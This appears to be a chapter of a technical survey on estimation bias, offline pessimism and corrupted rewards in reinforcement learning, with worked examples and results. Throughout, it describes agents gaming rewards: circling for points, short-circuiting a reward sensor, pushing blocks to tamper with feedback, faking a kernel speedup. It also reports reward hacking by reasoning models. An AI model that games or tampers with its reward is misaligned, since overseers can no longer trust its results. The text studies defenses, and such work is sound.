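Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, tested this concern with an algorithm whose bias they could adjust. Maxmin Q-learning keeps N estimates of each action's value. It takes the lowest estimate for each action and then uses the highest of these in the target. With N = 1, it is ordinary Q-learning. If M actions are equally good and the errors are uniform between −τ and τ, the average bias in the target is:

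γτ(1 − 2t), where t = [M × (M − 1) × … × 1] ÷ [(M + 1/N) × (M − 1 + 1/N) × … × (1 + 1/N)]

The formula gives these biases, as multiples of γτ:

| Estimates per action (N) | Two actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.78 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.40 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.13 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.44 |

Nearly removing the bias takes two estimates when there are two actions and four when there are eight. An agent that has two good actions in one state and eight in another therefore cannot be unbiased in both with the same number of estimates, N.

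Lan and colleagues ran the algorithms on two versions of the textbook problem, each with eight noisy actions. When the noisy branch was worth less than stopping, every algorithm found the best policy, and double Q-learning found it fastest. When the noisy branch was worth more, Q-learning was fastest and double Q-learning settled on the wrong policy. Overestimation led the agent to explore the noisy branch, which helped only when that branch was worth more than stopping.

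Overestimation is not a reliable way to encourage exploration. Algorithms that explore through optimism assign high values to actions the agent has rarely tried, and those values fall as evidence comes in. But van Hasselt points out that Q-learning still overvalued roulette bets after 100,000 trials.

Lan and colleagues also tested Maxmin Q-learning with noisy rewards in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to reach the top of a hill in as few steps as possible and the reward averages −1 per step. When they added a large amount of noise, Maxmin was much more stable than Q-learning, double Q-learning and a third method that averages past estimates. On seven other benchmark games, a neural-network version of Maxmin did as well as or better than the alternatives. But Lan and colleagues chose N from between 2 and 9, so these results do not show that a designer could pick a good value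 in advance.

### Getting stuck on a low estimate

Underestimation can also sustain itself. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, give an example with two states and γ = 0.99. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. The second state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so it is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Staying in the first state forever is worth 1.1/(1 − 0.99) = 110, so the agent should never leave.

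Now suppose each estimate has a fresh error, uniform between −1 and 1, and the current value of the first state is 100.162. Staying is then worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, and leaving is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The difference of 0.26 is small compared with the errors, so the algorithm chooses to stay only 62.2% of the time. The new value of the first state averages 0.622 × 100.26 + 0.378 × 100 = 100.162, the same as before. The low estimate leads to poor choices that make it correct on average.

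Ren and colleagues call such a value an approximate fixed point. Their example has another at 101.159, as well as the correct one at 110. They compare the incorrect ones to saddle points, flat places where an optimizer can stall for a long time but not permanently. TD3's method also has several in a slightly different example, and it is an open question whether ordinary Q-learning can have more than one. Ren and colleagues add a separate lower bound on each target value to rule out the low ones, and they report that this substantially improved learning on Atari games.

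### Training two networks

Double DQN has been standard for years, but it uses only part of double Q-learning. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) lists three features of the original method: it chooses and evaluates actions with different estimates, trains each estimate on targets from the other, and gives the two estimates different data. Double DQN has only the first. Its target network is an old copy of the network it is supposed to check, so their errors are similar. In the paper's tests on 57 Atari games, Double DQN overestimated in all of them except Montezuma's Revenge. The paper also points out that TD3's two critics learn from the same data and the same target, unlike the two estimates in double Q-learning.

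Deep Double Q-learning has all three features, though it separates the data only loosely. Its single network has two outputs, one for each set of values, and each output learns from targets that the other evaluates. At every update, the two outputs train on different samples from a shared store of past experience. The algorithm updates the network half as often per step of play as Double DQN does.

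Deep Double Q-learning outperformed Double DQN on 47 of the 57 games and overestimated less in 42 of the 57. Its aggregate score was 31% higher. Its less frequent updates do not explain the higher scores, because Double DQN did no better when Nagarajan and colleagues slowed its updates in the same way.

The least biased version did not score highest. Using two completely separate networks reduced overestimation much further and often led to underestimation, but the aggregate score was only 23% higher than Double DQN's. Giving each of these networks its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and substantially lowered the scores. One possible reason is that two outputs sharing most of a network can learn useful features of the game from each other's data, which separate networks cannot do.

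### An accurate estimate of the wrong reward

To measure overestimation, Nagarajan and colleagues compared predicted returns with the returns the agent then received. As is usual on Atari, they clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, so an event worth 1,000 points in the game counted the same as an event worth 1. An agent could predict its clipped return perfectly and still neglect the events that matter most to the score.

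The same limit applies to any difference between the observed reward and the true one. Suppose an action is truly worth v, but a flaw in the reward adds b to its observed value. Two estimates of the action's value are then v + b + e₁ and v + b + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are estimation errors. Double Q-learning prevents a high e₁ from both getting the action chosen and inflating its value. TD3 takes the smaller estimate, v + b + min(e₁, e₂). Neither method removes b, because both estimates contain it.

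The ReLU kernel's false 374-fold speedup is an error of this kind. Two tables trained on separate runs would both learn a value close to 374, and further training would only bring their values closer together.

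## Acting on the lowest plausible value

The methods of the previous section assume that an agent keeps acting, so that experience can eventually correct a bad estimate. The agent in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) had no such chance, because it practiced only in a learned simulator. Its task was a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. To build the simulator, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained neural networks on the recordings to predict the next frame and whether the player would die.

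In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The simulator's temperature setting controls how random its predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each agent for 100 rounds of the real game, where random play scores 210 on average.

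| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent survived almost the full minute without learning to dodge, then did slightly worse than random play in the real game. More randomness made the simulator's flaws harder to exploit, but at a temperature of 1.30 the simulator was so difficult that the agent learned less. Ha and Schmidhuber knew that 1.15 was the best setting only because they could test the agent in the real game.

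Offline reinforcement learning rules out that test during training. The agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, such as medical records or logs of human driving, because trial and error would be too expensive or dangerous. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why this makes high estimates so risky. An agent that can act will eventually try an action it overrates, and the disappointing result will lower its estimate. An offline agent never sees that result, yet training still moves its policy toward the actions with the highest estimates, including overrated actions that are missing from the data. Training therefore favors errors that nothing will correct, which makes offline learning the strongest case for building doubt about high estimates into the algorithm.

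### A lower bound for each option

Pessimism means ranking options by a lower bound on their value instead of by the estimate itself. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1, and the agent has n independent records of an option. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of these records is off by t or more, in either direction, is at most 2exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives:

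t = √(ln 40 ÷ 2n) ≈ 1.36/√n

With at least 95% confidence, the option's true average reward is no lower than its recorded average minus t.

| Option | Records | Recorded average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.36 | −0.36 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

A pessimistic agent chooses B, even though A's only record is perfect. Rewards cannot be below 0, so the bound of −0.36 from that single record does not rule out any possible value for A. Ten perfect records would raise A's bound to 0.57, and the agent would choose A.

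The penalty depends only on the number of records. An option with one record of 0.1 also loses 1.36, whereas shrinkage lowers an estimate more the further it lies above the prior mean. The lower bound requires limits on the reward but no prior. The averages here are unadjusted, so GiveWell's objection to a similar rule, that it penalizes the same uncertainty twice, does not apply.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen without the penalty. In its example, one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and every other option gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If a log contains thousands of records of the first option and one record of each of ten others, the chance that at least one of those ten records shows a reward of 1 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. When that happens, an agent that chooses the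 option with the highest recorded average picks one whose true average is only 0.25. More records of the first option would not help, since its recorded average is already correct. The paper also proves that for any log of 500 or more records, there is a problem in which choosing this way loses nearly 0.3 per choice, even though the best option accounts for more than 90% of the records.

### Why only the good option's records matter

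The lower bound avoids this loss for a reason that takes one line to prove. Let r(a) be an option's true average reward, r̂(a) its recorded average and b(a) its penalty, and suppose every recorded average is within its penalty of the truth. The agent picks the option â with the highest lower bound, while the best option is a*. Then:

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*)

The first step holds because the lower bound for â is valid, the second because no option has a higher lower bound than â, and the third because the best option's recorded average is at most b(a*) too low. The agent therefore loses at most twice the best option's penalty. If the log has 1,000 records of that option, this limit is about 0.09, however few records the other options have.

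An agent that picks the option with the highest average has a weaker guarantee. By the same reasoning, its loss is at most b(a*) + b(â), and b(â) may be very large if the chosen option has few records.

The proof needs all the bounds to hold at once, so Rashidinejad and colleagues divide the allowed error probability among the options. With ten options, the penalty rises from 1.36/√n to 1.73/√n.

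### Pessimism over many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the idea to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the end of the task:

1. Set the value of everything after the last step to zero.
2. For each state and action at the current step, use the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state.
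3. Subtract a penalty for the uncertainty in that estimate, and clip the result to the range of possible returns.
4. Use the highest result in each state as the state's value, then move one step earlier and repeat from the second instruction.

Suppose one action in a state has an estimated value of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5, while another has an estimate of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05. Ordinary value iteration chooses the first action and passes 0.9 back to earlier states. The pessimistic version chooses the second and passes back 0.55, so a lucky estimate does not spread. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the bonus used in optimistic exploration with the sign reversed.

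As long as the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors, the agent's loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur along its path. If these are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30 over three steps, the agent loses at most 0.80 out of a possible return of 3. The third step, which the data cover badly, accounts for 0.60 of that bound.

Jin and colleagues divide an offline agent's loss into two main parts. The first, which they call spurious correlation, is a form of the optimizer's curse, and the penalty removes it. The second, intrinsic uncertainty, is ignorance about the best policy's path, and no algorithm can remove it. They prove this for problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. No algorithm can have a better worst-case guarantee than theirs, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

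Earlier theoretical results usually depended on the data covering every state and action reasonably well, which real recordings rarely do. Jin and colleagues assume only that the recorded rewards and transitions come from the problem the agent has to solve. But if the data barely cover the best policy's path, the penalties along it are large and the guarantee is weak.

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with C*. For each state and action, they divide how often the best policy visits it by how often it appears in the data, and C* is the largest of these ratios. It equals 1 if an expert following the best policy produced all the data. If it is 10, everything the best policy does appears in the data at least a tenth as often as the policy does it. With a single state and N records, the upper bound on the agent's loss is proportional to √(C*/N), ignoring logarithms. An agent needs four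 times as many records to get the same bound if the best option makes up 1% of them instead of 4%.

This protection also applies to policies that are good but not the best. In the single-state case, the pessimistic agent does nearly as well as any option the data cover well, so it can still learn something useful when the best option is missing from the data.

For longer tasks with S states, the upper bound on the loss is proportional to √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)), again ignoring logarithms. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound about 316 times larger. Rashidinejad and colleagues believe that a sharper penalty and a less noisy estimator would remove part of this dependence on γ.

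Choosing the option with the highest lower bound is not always the best rule. If there is only one state and the best option supplies more than half the records, an agent can choose the most common option instead. When each of 100 records has an 80% chance of showing the best option, the chance of a wrong choice is less than one in a billion. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of their penalty can match the best possible rate both in this case and when the best option is rare. With two or more states, though, copying the most common option can keep failing in some of them however much data there is. For one-step decisions with two or more states, the lower bound is close to optimal at every level of coverage.

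### Pushing down unrecorded actions

Counting records is impossible when states are camera images or joint angles, because hardly any state occurs twice. Kumar and colleagues build pessimism into the training of the value network instead. For each recorded state s and action a₀, conservative Q-learning minimizes:

loss = α[ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀)] + ½[Q(s, a₀) − target]²

The sum covers every available action a. The second bracket is ordinary value learning, because its target is the usual one. In the first bracket, the logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, and α sets the strength of the pessimism.

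Suppose three actions have values of 2, 2 and 10. The logarithm of the sum of their exponentials is about 10. If the data contain one of the actions valued at 2, the first bracket is about 8, and training reduces it by lowering the value of 10 and raising that of the recorded action. If the recorded action is the one valued at 10, the bracket is less than 0.001, so it barely penalizes a high value when the data contain the action.

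With a large enough α, the network's average value for the agent's policy is at or below the true value. Kumar and colleagues prove this for tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not for deep networks in general. They also compared predicted values with the returns the policies actually earned on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The table shows the predicted value minus the true one, and includes TD3's method extended to as many as 20 estimates.

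| Source of the recordings | Conservative Q-learning | Lowest of 2 estimates | Lowest of 20 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partly trained policy | −7.5 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |
| A policy's training history | −10.9 | +15 million | +2,470 |
| A mix of partly trained and expert policies | −43.2 | +3.7 million | +24,050 |

Even the lowest of the 20 networks' estimates was far too high. The networks all learn from the same recordings, so they can all be wrong about what is missing from the recordings. A simpler version of conservative Q-learning, which lowers values without raising those of recorded actions, underestimated values by 157 on the first dataset.

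In 2020, conservative Q-learning greatly outperformed other methods on some tests, but not all. On D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert, it scored 91 on recordings that mixed random and expert play by a simulated walking robot. None of the other methods scored above 3. When a single policy had produced the recordings, conservative Q-learning was usually only about as good as the best alternative. On the Atari game Q*bert, with 1% of another agent's training data, it scored 14,012, compared with 384 for the next best method. With 10% of the data, it scored lower than older methods on two of the five games.

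### Penalizing an uncertain simulator

Another practical form of pessimism deals directly with the problem in the Doom experiment. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, also train an agent inside a learned simulator, but they reduce the reward wherever the simulator is unsure:

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the simulator's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the simulator cannot exceed its real return. The real return of the policy that MOPO learns is then at least the real return of any other policy minus twice the penalty that the other policy would incur. This guarantee has the same form as Jin and colleagues', with the simulator's errors in place of the errors in the value estimates.

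The penalty still lets the agent go beyond the behavior in the recordings. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated robot learning to run and changed the rewards to favor running while jumping as high as possible. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO averaged 4,017, and the same method without a penalty averaged 2,971. In a similar test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, and removing the penalty cut the average from 2,531 to 14.

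MOPO's results on D4RL were more mixed. It outperformed every competing method on recordings of a policy's whole training history, scoring 67.5 on Hopper compared with 49.8 without the penalty. But on Hopper recordings that included expert play, it scored only 23.7. Removing the penalty raised this to 56.0, and copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. MOPO also did poorly on recordings from a single partly trained policy, perhaps because they contained too few kinds of action for the simulator to learn from.

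### Measuring what the agent doesn't know

MOPO's guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the simulator's error. In practice, Yu and colleagues train several networks, each of which predicts the next state and a standard deviation, and set u to the largest of these standard deviations. They acknowledge that this u is not guaranteed to meet the requirement, but they found it accurate enough to work well.

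The value of u can be too high or too low. Suppose five networks predict where a robot's foot will land. On slippery ground, where the landing point is random, they might all correctly predict a mean of 10 centimeters with a standard deviation of 3. Then u is 3, even though the networks have made no error. For an unfamiliar movement, they might predict 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 centimeters, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. At least four of them must be badly wrong, but u is only 0.1.

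Researchers distinguish between aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data could reduce. Pooling the five predictions combines the two:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their predictions

For the slippery ground this gives 9 + 0, and for the unfamiliar movement 0.01 + 32. Penalizing the total guards against ignorance but also discourages actions whose outcomes are merely random. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted such penalties as measuring randomness, ignorance or both.

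Ensembles of value estimates have the same weakness, according to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper argues that even a large dataset can leave an agent ignorant if the policy that collected it kept choosing the same actions. It also criticizes taking the lowest estimate for each action separately, because this ignores how errors in the actions' values are related. For example, an error that raises every action's value equally does not change which action is best. The paper instead proposes using sets of plausible values that cover all the actions in a state together.

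The penalty is also hard to scale. *UNIQ* (2026) reports that disagreement between networks is low on familiar data and high on unfamiliar data, as a penalty requires, but that its size varies from task to task. A multiplier cautious enough for one robot may be far too weak for another. *UNIQ* therefore uses conformal calibration, which sets the width of an uncertainty range by checking predictions against known outcomes. But those outcomes have to come from the recordings, so they cannot show whether the scale is right for actions the recordings lack.

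Another approach is to stop relying on the estimate where it is least trustworthy. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an ordinary uncertainty penalty in regions where the estimate is reliable, and in its proof sets the penalty everywhere else to the largest possible return. In practice, it ends a simulated run as soon as the run enters an unreliable region. The loss is still guaranteed to be at most twice the penalty, plus a term that depends on how likely the best policy is to enter such regions.

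None of this has replaced the basic method. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), an agent that relied on a pessimistic subset of its learned models kept its value estimates below the true return throughout training, though the best number of models varied between datasets. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures uncertainty much as MOPO did, but warns that the measure may be inaccurate outside the data. It trains a set of policies that range from cautious to optimistic instead of fixing one penalty.

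### When the recorded reward is wrong

Caution learned offline may not last once an agent begins to act. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking when reasoning models were later trained online. The hacking arose outside the offline data, which is where pessimism is supposed to help.

Acting on the lowest plausible value includes no special check for faulty rewards in the data. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards come from the reward function the agent is supposed to maximize. If that function rewards the wrong behavior, the data will contain accurate records of those rewards, and more such records will make the penalty smaller.

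Suppose the boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon for points chooses its behavior from a log of 1,000 runs of circling and 1,000 runs of finishing the course, with average scores of 0.9 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower bounds are 0.86 and 0.56. Both behaviors have the same penalty, so pessimism leaves their ranking unchanged. If the log had only one run of circling, the bound for circling would be −0.46 and the agent would finish the course. But it would also reject a legitimate shortcut that appeared only once.

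Offline agents sometimes learn good behavior from wrong reward labels, but the guarantee does not cover this. It only limits how much reward, as labeled in the data, the agent misses, and a boat that circles forever misses very little of that reward.

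## Checking the reward against independent evidence

More records of the circling boat would not have shown that its scoring rule was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that even an agent free to explore cannot discover that its rewards are wrong if it learns only from them, unless its designers can assume something about how the rewards go wrong. One solution the paper proposes is to let the agent learn about a state's reward using information from outside that state.

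One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reward. To describe such cases, they extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state, which here lies between 0 and 1. The corrupt-reward version adds a corruption function Cₛ for each state s:

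observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s)

The function C might leave the reward unchanged in the kitchen, while in the shower it turns every reward into 1. C represents broken sensors, badly written rules and tampering in the same way, because it describes only the gap they produce between the true and observed rewards. The agent knows its state and the observed reward, but it never sees C or the true reward.

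Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the worlds the designers consider possible.

### Two worlds with the same rewards

Suppose the robot can either bake cakes or stand in the shower, and consider two possible worlds:

| World | Baking: true reward | Baking: observed reward | Shower: true reward | Shower: observed reward |
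|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

The robot should bake in world A and shower in world B, but it observes the same rewards in both. If it spends a fraction x of its time in the shower, its average regret is 0.7x in world A and 0.7(1 − x) in world B. These add up to 0.7, so its average regret is at least 0.35 in at least one of the worlds, however much experience it has.

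The proof of the general "no free lunch" theorem builds such a partner for any world. It replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and changes the corruption function so that the observed reward stays the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest true returns any policy could collect in the original world over t steps. An agent that collects G there collects t − G in the partner world, where the best possible return is t − m. Its regret is therefore M − G in the original world and G − m in the partner world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy, no agent can cut the worst-case regret by more than half. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests language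 models on a similar pair of worlds, in which a scorekeeper is either honest or lying.

The theorem allows any corruption function, so a stronger assumption about the corruption can avoid its conclusion. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), for example, assumes that an adversary corrupts only a portion of the reward samples and that the rest come from the true distribution. Under that assumption, a robot that kept returning to the shower would sometimes get a correct reading, but the short-circuited sensor is wrong every time.

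### Treating the reward as evidence

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes observed reward. If a technician told it that the shower's sensor was broken, it would have no reason to leave, because it would still expect a reward of 1 there. An agent that hadn't yet found the shower might use the warning to find it.

Everitt and colleagues compare it with an agent that maximizes expected true reward and uses observed rewards only as evidence. This agent would leave the shower if it thought the sensor was probably broken. An earlier proposal, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also used the reward signal to infer what the designers want. It added a rule that the agent's actions should not alter its belief about what they want, so the agent could not gain by manipulating the evidence.

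Everitt and colleagues show that both agents, including the true-reward one, can lose nearly all the available reward even under assumptions that make the task easy. Only a few states are corrupt, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Good states are also common. At least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least 90% have 0.1 or more.

Suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. In one world, all of these are correct. In another, the true rewards of the states that appear to be worth 0.1 and 1.0 are swapped. Only those two states are corrupt, and the agent cannot tell the worlds apart. If it considers the first world more likely, it stays in the state with the observed reward of 1.0. If it is actually in the second world, it loses 0.9 per step compared with the best policy. With n states, the loss is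 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for a hundred states.

Distrusting the highest score does not help. If the agent distrusts a perfect 1.0 and settles for 0.9, there is another possible world in which the 0.9 is false and the state that appears to be worth 0.1 is the best. The designers might also guarantee that some states are free of corruption, but with ordinary rewards the agent learns only the value of each of those states when it visits them.

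These are worst cases. If the agent's prior is right about how often and where corruption occurs, no other policy earns more true reward on average. Shrinkage also depends on the prior being right, but there the designers could check it by measuring how the chosen options turned out. An agent that never observes a true reward cannot do this. Everitt and colleagues propose quantilization, which needs no extra information, and a second remedy that changes what the agent can observe.

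### Looking from another state

With ordinary rewards, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a fault there inflates the reward, no other observation can contradict it. Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states too. In each state, the agent receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may be a different one. The report is blank if the agent can't observe that reward from its current state. Any corruption in the report depends on where the agent is when it receives it.

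Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, each worth 0 or 1, and an agent that knows at most one state is corrupt. Each pair below gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

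With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that the reports from both states were false, which the agent knows is impossible. With ordinary rewards, the agent can rule out only (1, 0). State 2 might be worth 0 but look good because of a fault, or state 1 might be worth 1 but look bad because of a fault.

Two vantage points are enough here only because they agree. If state 1 had reported (0, 1) and state 2 had reported (1, 1), the agent would know that one of them was corrupt, but not which. The general condition is that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state from at least one of the following:

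- a vantage point that is known to be safe
- more than 2q vantage points, when at most q states are corrupt

The proof for the larger group uses a majority vote. If two states may be corrupt, five vantage points include at least three uncorrupted ones, which all agree. With only four, the vote might split evenly. When the condition holds, the true-reward agent's average regret per step falls to zero over time, whereas the same agent could lose 0.9 per step without decoupled feedback.

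When an agent writes kernels, evaluators can detect tampered timing by using a clock that the agent cannot access. Rerunning the original harness does not provide an independent check.

### Which kinds of feedback qualify

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to four ways of teaching an agent what to do:

| Source of information | What the agent can check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only the state it is in | Fails unless there is no corruption |
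| A human's actions | Mostly states it could soon reach | Better, but often too few vantage points |
| Stories | Any state that a story can describe, from many places | Can meet the majority condition |
| Occasional careful evaluation | Any state, from a safe place such as the lab | Can meet the safe-vantage condition |

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent observes a person who knows the true reward and infers it from what the person does. The verdict on learning from human actions in this way was controversial, because some safety researchers thought such an agent would be immune to corruption. They reasoned that its goal is to learn the true reward, so it gains nothing by corrupting the evidence.

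Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two rooms. Whenever the robot lets the person's action decide where they go from room 2, it observes the person trying to stay, and they stay half the time. The person may prefer room 2 but be able to stay there only half the time. Or the person may be trying to get to room 1 and succeeding half the time, while the robot's sensors misread the attempt. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the robot can't learn which is right from room 1 because the person's actions have no effect there. If it assigns a lower probability to a sensor fault, it will stay in room 2 forever, even if the person prefers room 1. This failure requires a more elaborate setup than the shower example, so such agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

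### When the sources share an error

The most important objection to checking one source against another is that both may be wrong in the same way. Suppose two reports each have a 10% chance of labeling a bad state good. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have the same cause, both are wrong 10% of the time, and adding more reports with the same flaw would not help. For example, the ReLU kernel's shortcut would have passed any number of test harnesses that drew inputs only from between 0 and 1.

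Everitt and colleagues accept this. Their no-free-lunch theorem also applies to decoupled feedback, because the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is consistently corrupt. They defend the limit on corrupt states mainly for sensor faults, which depend on where the agent is. The limit is less plausible for human irrationality or biased evaluations, which could affect reports everywhere.

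In reply, they suggest combining different kinds of evidence, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, other people's behavior, stories and their parents' judgments. This is good advice if the sources fail for different reasons, as a clock and a person reading the code probably do. But the designers still have to choose q, and if the errors were consistent, the designers couldn't tell from them that q was too low.

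### What the extra feedback costs

Decoupled feedback can also take a lot of time and effort. The proof that an agent can learn the true rewards assumes the agent explores at random until it has seen every state from every vantage point. With 25 states, four actions and an average of five steps between the states farthest apart, the bound on the expected time is about 328 billion steps. A more sensible exploration strategy would be much faster, but someone would still have to supply information about states that may be irrelevant to the task.

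*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that reduces this burden by asking a supervisor only about the agent's current state. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. This rating, called approval, accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent tries to maximize only its next rating.

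Suppose collecting apples deserves a rating of 1, and pressing a button deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent is rated on the actions it takes, pressing the button receives a rating of 10 and collecting receives 1. Now suppose the rated action is chosen separately from the action the agent takes, and the agent presses the button half the time. The button then adds an average of 5 to every rating, whichever action is being rated. Collecting is rated 6 on average and pressing the button 5, so collecting still rates higher by 1.

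Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D room where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. In the table, the agents trained on approval use policy gradients, a method that makes highly rated actions more likely.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
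| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, which gives the agent no reason to set up future tampering. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

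The ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards, and the agents took roughly 100 million steps, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much work human supervision would take. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier approval-based systems that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But decoupled ratings may be harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine the results of actions that the agent doesn't take.

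Their proof also assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally, which they think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. An action that raised only its own ratings would violate it. They suspect decoupling would still work if the agent rarely chose such actions to begin with, but they have not proved this.

### The written reward as evidence

The reward function is also evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as an observation about the designer's goals, made with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt but doesn't consider that it might meet lava.

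The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return in training)

The return comes from the behavior that the written reward produces, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Since the training environment has no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava explains Alice's choice just as well as one that ignores lava. The robot can therefore be confident about the reward for grass but unsure about the reward for lava.

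It also has to plan cautiously. Suppose each step costs 1, and crossing the lava might add −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability.

| Route | Lava adds −10 | Lava adds 0 | Lava adds +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava, 5 steps | −15 | −5 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Around the lava, 9 steps | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximizes the average still crosses the lava, just as it would if it took Alice's reward literally, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case.

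In simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava when it could identify the terrain directly. In another test, two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The robot avoided the lava and went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still worked well when Alice had fitted her reward to those measurements, but less well when her reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier.

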